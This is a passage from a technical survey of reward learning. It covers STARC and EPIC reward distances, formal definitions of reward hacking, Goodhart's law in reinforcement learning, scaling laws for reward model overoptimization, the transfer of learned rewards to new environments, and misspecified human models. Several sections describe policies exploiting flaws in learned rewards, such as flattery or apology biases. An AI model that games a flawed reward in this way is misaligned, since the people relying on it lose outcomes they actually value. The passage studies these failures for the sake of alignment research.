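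Any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Let $W$ be the worst-case loss as a share of the true range. If one measure satisfies $L d \le W \le U d$ and another satisfies $L' d' \le W \le U' d'$, then $L d \le W \le U' d'$, so $d$ is at most $U'/L$ times $d'$. By the same argument, $d'$ is at most $U/L'$ times $d$. Another such measure could still be easier to compute.

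The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and they guarantee only that $U$ exists. In an environment where $U$ is large, even a small distance may allow a serious loss.

### Three actions and a near miss

An environment with one state and three actions shows how the distance behaves. Suppose the true rewards for the actions are (1, 0, 0) and the learned rewards are (1, 0.9, 0). Action 1 is best under both.

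With only one state, shaping can only add a constant, so the first step is to subtract each reward's mean. This gives (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) and (0.37, 0.27, −0.63). Dividing these vectors by their lengths, 0.82 and 0.78, gives (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) and (0.47, 0.34, −0.81). These are 0.92 apart, and half of that is 0.46.

This distance is large even though the two rewards agree on the best action. Suppose an agent takes action 1 with probability 90% and action 3 with probability 10%. Under the learned reward, this mix is worth 0.9 per step, the same as always taking action 2, so switching to action 2 loses nothing. Under the true reward, the switch loses 0.9 of the range. The table gives the same calculation for other learned rewards.

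| Learned rewards | Best action | STARC distance | Worst loss, as a share of the true range |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9, 0) | 1 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| (1, 1.1, 0) | 2 | 0.54 | 1 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |

STARC gives the rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 1.1, 0) similar distances from the true reward, although an agent that found the best policy for the first would lose nothing and one that found the best policy for the second would lose everything. STARC is strict because it accounts for any change of policy that does not lower the learned reward, including changes between two mediocre policies. That suits reinforcement learning, which often stops short of the best policy, but it is too pessimistic for an agent that reliably finds it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest looking for weaker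 ones.

### EPIC, the earlier distance

Gleave and colleagues called their own measure EPIC, for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison". It also removes shaping and scaling, but without using the transition function, by averaging over states and actions drawn from a fixed distribution. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

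If an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward, its regret is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the size of the true reward and $K$ grows when the sample gives little weight to steps that the best policies take. With a uniform sample in the two rooms, $K$ is 8 and the whole multiplier is at least 900. Since the true range there is 10, the bound tells us nothing unless the distance is below about 0.01.

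The *STARC* paper objects that the EPIC bound depends on the size of the reward's numbers, which can be enormous even when all policies earn nearly the same total. A huge reward on an impossible step would have this effect. A small EPIC distance therefore does not guarantee that the loss is small relative to the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward. The paper also objects that EPIC can put a positive distance between two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had already acknowledged that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and argued that no distance could do so for arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same and even a terrible reward causes no regret. STARC avoids this problem by tying the distance to one environment, which limits what it guarantees about others.

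Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the STARC estimates ranked the rewards correctly by closeness, but the values were far off. A reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. Outside small environments, an estimated STARC distance is therefore better for comparing learned rewards than for certifying any one.

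### No imperfect reward is completely safe

A learned reward might be incomplete but still safe if it left out some of what people want without ever favouring the worse of two policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) tested this idea mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable reward may score two policies equally even when people prefer one of them.

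Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable only if the robot never randomises. If it can randomise, cleaning only the attic half the time scores 0.5 under this reward and always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0, although the owner prefers the clean kitchen.

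This happens in every finite environment. Among all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. The three-action case shows the idea behind the proof. Under the true reward, action 2 is worth the same as action 3. Under the learned reward (1, 0.9, 0), it is worth the same as taking action 1 90% of the time and action 3 otherwise. A policy that takes action 1 less often than that, such as 45% of the time, and action 3 otherwise is therefore better than action 2 under the true reward but worse under the learned one. Whenever two rewards place a policy at different points on the scale from worst to best, some mix of the worst and best policies is better than that policy under one reward and worse under the other.

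Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies helps, because some imperfect but unhackable reward then always exists. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only reversals involve policies that no training process would find, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change. Even when a pair is hackable, hacking may not happen. They recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more leniently, as occurring only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy the designer started with.

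### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that pursuing a slightly wrong reward will help at first and then do harm.

The learned rewards (1, 1.1, 0) produce this pattern. Suppose the agent starts by choosing among the three actions at random, for a true reward of 0.33 per step, and always changes its policy in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. At first it moves probability from action 3 to the other two, and the true reward rises to 0.48. Once the probability of action 3 reaches zero, the agent can raise the learned reward only by shifting probability from action 1 to action 2, and the true reward falls to 0.

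Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same thing happens in larger environments. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function determines the direction in which reward rises fastest. If the true and learned directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving from the interior in the learned direction at first raises the true reward too. When the path reaches a face it has to turn, and each turn may send it in a direction that lowers the true reward.

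The experiments tested this in grids, trees and random environments, pairing a random true reward with learned rewards at various distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Since the errors were random, this figure is not an estimate of how often rewards learned from people would produce this pattern.

An agent can avoid the fall by stopping early. If the angle between the rewards is at most $\theta$, it stops when the gain in learned reward per unit of change in behaviour drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the learned reward after the first STARC step. For the learned rewards (1, 1.1, 0), the angle is 65 degrees and the threshold is 0.78. The gain is 0.86 before the bend and 0.07 after it, so the agent stops at the bend and keeps its 0.48.

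For (1, 0.9, 0), the rule also stops the agent at the bend, with a true reward of 0.53, although continuing would have raised it to 1. The agent cannot tell these two cases apart, so it has to give up the gain in one to avoid the loss in the other. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall but reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable bound on the angle. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

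### Low error and high regret

Training minimises the error on a dataset rather than the STARC distance, and a low error there is compatible with the highest possible regret. Suppose the data contain action 2 only once in every 1,000 choices. The learned rewards (1, 1.1, 0) then have a mean squared error of about 0.001, and the error would be similarly low on a test set from the same source. Yet the best policy for these rewards takes action 2 every time, so its regret is the full range of the true reward. Optimisation leads the agent away from the situations in which anyone checked the reward and towards errors that raise the learned reward.

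Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised answers against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

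$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

In both formulas the score rises and later falls, with $\alpha$ setting the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. The best-of-$n$ formula, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peak scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

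Such a fall requires errors that get worse as optimisation continues. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes, for example, a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Random noise alone would not cause a fall. If a learned score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, half of any gain in the learned score is real, so the true score keeps rising.

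Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

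$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

They tested the prediction about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$. This relationship explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well. By this law, the 500-fold increase in data raises the peak by only about 40%. They optimised by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed model, and left tests with human judgements and with full policy training to later work.

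Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Their judges were language models that compared two stories, and a larger judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. On a fixed test set, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

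In one setting, the policy trained against a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the main measurements. The judge agreed with the gold standard 83% of the time after special training and only 60% without it, yet the policy trained against the version without special training finished higher, at 542. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference between their results, and a smaller follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. The experiment still shows that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor basis for choosing a reward to optimise.

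### What regularisation repairs

The KL penalty in RLHF limits how much damage a wrong reward can do. For a single choice of answer, Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL divergence of $K$ from the original model can change the expected true reward by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ of its range. A divergence of 0.02 can therefore raise or lower the expected true reward by at most a tenth of its range. Useful optimisation often involves much larger divergences. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6, for which the bound is larger than the whole range and so provides no guarantee.

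The penalty does not correct the learned reward. With learned rewards of (1, 1.1, 0) and a random starting policy, the best penalty strength gives action 1 a probability of 42% and action 2 a probability of 52%. A stronger penalty brings the policy closer to random choice, and a weaker one makes action 2 more likely. No strength makes action 1 the most likely, because the penalised policy still gives higher probabilities to actions with higher learned rewards.

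Gao and colleagues found much the same in practice. In their experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not measurably improve the gold score at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

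A designer can at least match the strength of the penalty to the evidence. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the permitted divergence should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Allowing less divergence gives up some improvement that the data could support, and allowing more risks optimising for errors in the learned reward.

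## Using a learned reward in a new environment

A learner can infer from noisy demonstrations how the true reward ranks policies, but only under the transition function and discount factor the demonstrator faced. Russell originally argued for learning rewards on the grounds that they carry over to new circumstances better than policies do. A household robot would need its learned reward to carry over, because it will work in homes where nobody has demonstrated anything. Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations from a single environment cannot guarantee that the learned reward will rank policies correctly in a different one, however small the difference.

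### A more patient agent

The shaped two-room reward gives 19 for moving into B, −1 for staying there, −20 for leaving and 0 for staying in A. It ranks policies exactly as the true reward does when the discount factor is 0.9, but not when it is 0.99. With the higher discount factor, an agent that goes from A to B and stays there earns 19 − 0.99 × 100 = −80, whereas staying in A earns 0. A single round trip from A loses 0.8. An agent that starts in B loses 100 by staying and only 20 by leaving for good. The best policy is therefore to go to A and stay there, which earns nothing under the true reward, while staying in B would earn 100.

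To see why, let $g$ be the new discount factor and split the shaped reward into two parts:

$$R + 0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) \;=\; \big[R + g\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] \;-\; (g-0.9)\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed term is ordinary shaping under the new discount factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. The remaining term penalizes every step into a state with a high potential. If A has a potential of 0, a step into B is in effect worth $1-(g-0.9)\Phi(B)$. If B has a potential of 20 and $g = 0.99$, the step is worth −0.8, so the learned reward ranks all policies in the opposite order to the true one, and the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1.

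For any $g$ above 0.9, a potential for B above $1/(g-0.9)$ has the same effect. This threshold is about 11 at $g = 0.99$, 100 at 0.91, and 1,000 at 0.901. All of these potentials fit demonstrations at a discount factor of 0.9 equally well. For $g$ below 0.9, a sufficiently negative potential reverses the order.

### A door that sometimes sticks

In training, "move" always works, so the data don't show what a failed move is worth. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 1,000 for a failed "move" in A. If moves from A then fail 1% of the time, each attempt is worth 0.99 + 10 = 10.99 on average. Under the learned reward, the best policy for an agent in B is to keep going back to A and trying the door again. Starting in B, this policy is worth about 52, compared with 10 for staying. Under the true reward, it is worth about 5, half the maximum.

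If the learned reward for a failed move were −1,000 instead, an agent that started in A would never try the door and would earn 0. When failures are rarer, the error in the learned reward must be larger to do the same damage. At a failure rate of one in a hundred, the agent leaves B if the learned reward for a failed move is above about 111. At one in a million, the threshold is about 1.1 million. The training data don't rule out rewards above either threshold.

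The error can arise even from steps that occurred in training. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the ground is slippery in training, so an agent trying to go right lands with equal probability on the square directly to its right or on either diagonal square beside that one. A reward of 1 for each of these three squares averages 1, as does a reward of −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one. With matching choices for the other directions, the two rewards are equivalent on slippery ground. On dry ground, where the agent always lands where it aims, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

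### What the theorems cover

If behaviour is unaffected by next-state redistribution and the new transition function differs from the old one in at least one state, then every group of rewards that cannot be distinguished using the data contains pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds for a new discount factor if behaviour is unaffected by potential shaping and the agent's actions influence the next state in at least one state. Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy behaviour are all unaffected by both next-state redistribution and potential shaping.

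These results apply only partly to rewards learned from noisy comparisons. Such comparisons, if they cover clips of every length, determine the reward of every possible step. This leaves no ambiguity from shaping, so changing the discount factor does no harm. New transitions then matter only if they allow steps that were impossible before, and a rater could judge even those steps from a staged clip of a failed move.

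The theorems also allow every reward function, including ones nobody would find plausible. An algorithm that prefers small rewards would assign 0 to a failed move, which happens to be right. But if a failed move traps the person's hand, the true value might be −1,000. The same algorithm would still assign 0 and produce an agent that readily tries the door. Skalse and Abate point out that a preference for simple or sparse rewards can give good results with high probability if true rewards usually have that form.

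A stricter assumption about what the reward depends on can remove the problem. Assuming that it depends only on where a step ends rules out the 1,000 for a failed move, as it already did the shaped two-room reward. Assuming that it depends only on the state and action is not always enough, because combinations of redistribution and shaping can still satisfy that assumption.

### Watching the same person twice

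A second environment can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. For maximum causal entropy behaviour and rewards that depend on the state and action, one environment leaves a family of possible rewards, with one free number per state. If the same person, or someone with the same reward, acts under a different discount factor or transition function, the second record gives another family, and the true reward must belong to both. Cao and colleagues show that the two families share a single reward, up to an added constant, if the environments are different enough. The exact condition, with tildes marking the second environment and $w$ and $\tilde w$ standing for any functions of the state, is that the equation

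$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant.

Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 satisfy this in the two rooms. Someone with the true reward goes to B 73% of the time at either discount factor. Someone with the shaped reward also goes to B 73% of the time at 0.9, but only 31% of the time at 0.99, where the effective value of B is −0.8.

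A change in the transitions can also be enough. In the crossed-wires case, if the observer also watches the person after the swap, only one reward on states and actions fits both records, up to an arbitrary constant. It gives 1.11 for every step that begins in B, whatever the action. This reward ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, because being in B one step later is worth 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1.

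With limited data, the environments need to differ by more than the theorem requires. A hundred choices at each of the discount factors 0.9 and 0.99 would give an estimate of B's potential with a typical error of about 3.5. With 0.9 and 0.91, the error would be about 32, large enough to make avoiding B look optimal at 0.99. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly redundant.

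A deadline can provide the variation within a single environment. Just before the end, choices depend only on the immediate reward because there is no future to consider. With one step left, someone with the true two-room reward still goes to B 73% of the time, while someone with the shaped reward almost always does, because the shaped reward makes B worth 19 more than the alternative. According to Cao and colleagues, Kim and colleagues analysed this way of identifying rewards in 2021 for deterministic environments, assuming that the reward does not change over time and that there is no additional reward at the end. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to stochastic environments with a known final reward, and describe the environments in which the reward can be identified.

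### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations are expensive, so it matters which environments the learner asks for. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit earlier work, including a 2022 paper by Rolland and colleagues on learning from several experts, with showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. They then ask which environments a learner should choose from a fixed set. Their algorithm assumes a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and has two phases:

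1. The learner requests demonstrations in each environment in turn until its estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

The algorithm judges how informative an environment is by calculating how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the weights changed slightly in each direction.

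The guarantee covers environments outside the set too. If $N$ is the number of demonstrations, the loss in a new environment is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{N} + g_\perp B^2,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ counts the independent directions in the reward that the training environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ also allows for noise in the demonstrations. The first term shrinks with more data. The second depends on $B$, the largest size the weights can have, and on $g_\perp$, which measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no training environment reveals. More demonstrations from the same set cannot reduce it.

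This second term largely reconciles the guarantee with the impossibility theorems. Skalse and Abate do not bound the size of the reward, so even a tiny change in the environment can magnify an undetected error without limit. If the reward is bounded, a new environment that hardly depends on the unseen directions causes little loss. Similarly, in the two-room example, if the potential of B cannot exceed 10, avoiding B is not optimal for any discount factor between 0.9 and 1. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore needs both a credible bound on the reward's size and training environments that reveal the parts of the reward that matter later.

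Villin and colleagues tried the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 environments, or from only one of them, and was then tested on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly diverse" sets, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of environments, while in the "unevenly diverse" sets some pairs were much more alike than others.

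| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase algorithm | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the last two rows, a reward learned by single-environment IRL transferred worse than a copy of the expert's behaviour, which contradicts the usual argument for learning rewards. With several environments, the learned reward did better than the copy, but in the unevenly diverse sets the advantage was small unless the learner actively chose its environments.

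Another test used 100 random mazes. Choosing mazes actively from the start took 20 demonstrations to match what 100 achieved when the mazes were taken in turn. The active method often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which revealed that the ordinary squares were all worth the same. However, the version that scored best skips the first phase, which the theoretical guarantee requires. The tests also used simulated experts that followed the behavioural model exactly.

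### Lessons from a teacher who knows the reward

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher who knows the true reward and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible. They prove that even unlimited feedback of every kind in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, if another environment offers contrasts that the first lacks. For example, if every route through a building passes through the same hallway, feedback there can't show whether people like the hallway, but feedback in a second building with a way around it could.

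In their model the teacher makes no mistakes, so each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible reward weights. Their algorithm first picks environments that together allow every available constraint to be imposed, then picks demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops that impose them. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards the most when there were only five pieces of feedback, and comparisons did when feedback was unlimited, much as in Jeon and colleagues' simulations.

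They generated 50 small grid worlds with the same reward and kept 10 for testing. Rewards taught by the algorithm led to no regret in the test worlds with any of the four kinds of feedback, and to almost none in a second set of worlds containing lava. The same amount of feedback drawn at random from the training worlds led to clearly more regret. The algorithm used about 4 to 7 grid worlds on average, and up to 12 of the lava worlds when the teacher could give only emergency stops. The results suggest that a few well-chosen environments can be enough, although a learner that does not know the reward could not choose its training examples this well.

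### Spurious features in language models

Reward models for language have a similar problem. In the training comparisons, better answers may also tend to be longer or to agree with the user, so a reward model can predict the raters' choices from length or agreement. Researchers call these features spurious because they accompany good answers without making them good. They stop reliably predicting quality when the mix of answers changes, as it does once a policy starts to optimise the reward.

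Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, study when an algorithm can recover the factors that matter. They suppose that hidden factors generate each text, and that the designer can name and measure a spurious attribute such as length. If the attribute takes at least two values, and changing it shifts the distribution of every factor connected to it strongly enough, an algorithm with unlimited data can separate out the factors that are independent of the attribute. A reward model trained on only these factors cannot exploit the attribute, but it also loses anything useful connected to the attribute, such as thoroughness if thorough answers are usually longer.

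They tested this by adding "Yes, you are right." to training answers so that agreement usually accompanied correctness, then weakening that link in the test data. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 47%, while theirs stayed at 63% or above. In a second test, the positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. When that pattern changed, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 31%, well below chance, and theirs fell to 60%. The method clearly reduced the reliance on shortcuts, but a reward model with 60% accuracy is still weak.

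Listing every spurious feature in advance is hard. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a language model's internal representation of an answer into two parts without naming any spurious features. The reward depends only on the first part, and training removes from the second whatever helps to predict the raters' choices. When they added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, their model lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy on test data from the same source, compared with 11.4 for a standard reward model. On mathematics problems from other sources, policies trained on their reward got 89.6% right, compared with 83.1% for the standard one. They give no conditions under which the split must be correct. The training objective alone does not ensure it, because a spurious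 feature also predicts the raters' choices and so can end up in the part that determines the reward.

Variation between raters offers a more principled solution when nobody can name the spurious features. In a second theorem, Ng and colleagues show that the factors common to all raters can be recovered if each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors and the weights vary enough. These are the right factors if every rater responds to everything that matters and no spurious factor influences them all. The experiments did not test this approach. If one rater likes long answers and another likes flattery, comparing their ratings can reveal both biases. But if a confident tone sways every rater, it looks the same in the data as something they value.

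## When the model of human behaviour is wrong

Nearly every guarantee so far has assumed that people choose as the learner's model predicts. No real person does so exactly, and Skalse and Abate note that researchers can detect differences between human behaviour and behaviour simulated from the standard models. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model and the real one. For value alignment, it matters whether a small mismatch leads to only a small error in the learned reward.

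Suppose the learner assumes that behaviour comes from a model $f$, while the person really follows a different model $g$. The learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$. With unlimited data, it settles on some reward $R_H$ that would produce the same policy under its own assumption:

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) calls $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$ whatever the true reward is. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. The definition also requires $f$ to lead to an equivalent reward when $f$ is correct, and it excludes any $g$ that produces behaviour that is impossible under $f$. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces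 equivalence with a distance, usually STARC, and calls $f$ robust up to $\epsilon$ if the distance between $R_H$ and $R^*$ never exceeds $\epsilon$.

### Errors that do no harm

For the equivalence version, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard model can absorb.

| Assumed model | When the policy ordering survives an error | When the optimal policies survive an error |
|---|---|---|
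| Optimal | Never | Never |
| Boltzmann-rational | Only if the error is in $\beta$ | Only if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only if the error is in $\alpha$ | No simple condition known |

The result for the optimality model follows almost directly from the definition. The learner returns a reward whose best actions are exactly the ones it observed. If the true reward has the same best actions, the person took exactly the best actions, so the model was right.

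An error in $\beta$ is harmless because it only changes the scale of the reward, which does not affect the ranking of policies. This holds even if $\beta$ depends on the person's reward, as long as it is the same in every state.

Suppose the person has $\beta = 1$ in room A and is more careful in room B, with $\beta = 2$. The learner, still assuming 1 everywhere, infers that a mistake in B loses twice as much reward as a mistake in A. It still finds the optimal policy, because the person's most frequent action in each room is the best one, but it ranks other policies incorrectly. Never moving and always moving are equally good under the true reward, while under the learned reward always moving earns 5 less.

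Many kinds of inconsistent behaviour meet the condition for recovering the optimal policies, but some familiar behaviour does not. A person who usually gives in to a temptation they would rather resist fails it, because they do not take the best action most often. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator can also fail it, by favouring a worse action because it keeps more choices open.

Skalse and Abate argue that new behavioural models will probably follow the same pattern. They prove that if a model's policy changes continuously with the reward but does not depend on the reward's scale, the model must predict the same behaviour for every reward. A useful model should therefore depend on scale, and errors that resemble a change of scale will then be harmless.

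### A wrong discount factor

Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of $y$ now and a reward of $x$ in five steps. Then $0.9^5 x = y$, so $x$ is 1.69 times $y$. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 solves $0.99^5 x = y$ and infers that $x$ is only 1.05 times $y$. If a machine using this estimate later chooses for the person between $x$ and $1.3y$, both available immediately, it will choose $1.3y$, although the person would prefer $x$.

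The error in this example shrinks as the assumption improves. A learner that assumes 0.95 infers a ratio of 1.29, and one that assumes 0.91 infers 1.60. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor or transition function would generally lead to a similar ranking of policies, and left the question to later work. A year later, they found that this is not guaranteed. If the assumed discount factor or transition function differs from the real one at all, none of the standard models guarantees a STARC distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference. A distance of 0.5 is large, since 0.46 was enough to allow a loss of 90% of the true range in the three-action example.

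The proof relies on pairs of people who behave identically but have very different rewards, so a learner has to give both people the same reward. If their true rewards are a distance of 1 apart, the learned reward must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two true rewards. Two people with the true two-room reward and the shaped one would be such a pair, since these rewards produce the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 but rank all policies in opposite orders at 0.99.

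The people in these pairs become stranger as the error shrinks, because reversing the order then takes a larger potential for room B. The example with $x$ and $y$ has only one unknown ratio, which rules out such people, so a small error in the discount factor does little harm there.

A wrong discount factor is less of a problem for imitation. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner is wrong only about the discount factor, the learner picks a reward that makes the person's most frequent actions optimal under the wrong factor. Those actions are also the best ones for the person under the right factor, so an agent trained with the same wrong factor in the same environment acts well. The error appears when somebody corrects the factor, changes the environment or reads the reward as what the person values. Errors in the transition function are less likely to cancel, because an agent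 trained in the real environment learns from the real transitions.

There may be no correct discount factor. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, meaning steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. If someone values a reward after $t$ steps at $1/(1+0.139t)$ of its immediate value, a discount factor of 0.9 matches their valuation at five steps. But if they are indifferent between $y$ now and $x$ in 20 steps, $x$ is worth 3.8 times as much as $y$ to them, while a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that it is worth 8.2 times as much.

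Restricting the possible rewards can remove some of these problems. If rewards depend only on the state and action, no two of them differ by next-state redistribution alone, so some error in the model's transition function may be harmless. If only one kind of step has any reward, shaping is impossible and an error in the discount factor may be harmless too, but Skalse and Abate point out that the discount factor then has no effect on which policies are optimal. These restrictions help only if the true reward has the assumed form and the learner considers only rewards of that form.

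### Small changes in behaviour

A bias that hardly affects what people do can still cause a large error in the learned reward. Skalse and Abate call $g$ a $\delta$-perturbation of $f$ if the two models' policies for the same reward are never more than $\delta$ apart. These perturbations include every bias with a small effect on behaviour, and also the sampling error when a learner estimates a policy from limited data. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward always stays within $\epsilon$ of the true one exactly when rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart always produce policies more than $\delta$ apart. No continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, meets this condition in STARC distance for any $\epsilon$ below 1, however small $\delta$ is.

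The two rooms show why. When $\beta = 1$, someone who values B 0.01 more than A goes to B 50.25% of the time, and someone who values A 0.01 more goes there 49.75% of the time. Their policies differ by half a percentage point, but the two people rank all policies in opposite orders. The proof uses only rewards like these, which are very close to zero everywhere. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that people are unlikely to have such rewards and that algorithms are unlikely to return them.

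Skalse and Abate prove in their appendix that the problem remains even if every reward must have some minimum size, or if all rewards are rescaled to the same size, because shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour. If B has a potential of 20, the first person's rewards become 18.01 for moving into B, −1.99 for staying there, −20 for leaving and 0 for staying in A. The second person's become 17.99, −2.01, −20 and 0. Every reward except the one for staying in A is now far from zero, but the two people behave as before and still have opposite preferences.

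A better restriction would limit the part of the reward that affects choices. For example, an analyst might know that the person values one room at least 0.5 more than the other, but not which one. The person would then go to B either at least 62% of the time or at most 38%, and no slight perturbation could confuse the two cases. In larger problems, very strong preferences also make different rewards hard to distinguish. With a single state and $\beta = 1$, people with rewards of (20, 0, 0) and (20, 10, 0) for three actions both take the first action more than 99.99% of the time, although their rewards are 0.26 apart.

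### The case for a gentler error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, although it also began with an impossibility result. In any environment with continuous actions, and for any dataset and assumed model, the paper constructs a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions in every state. Each recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

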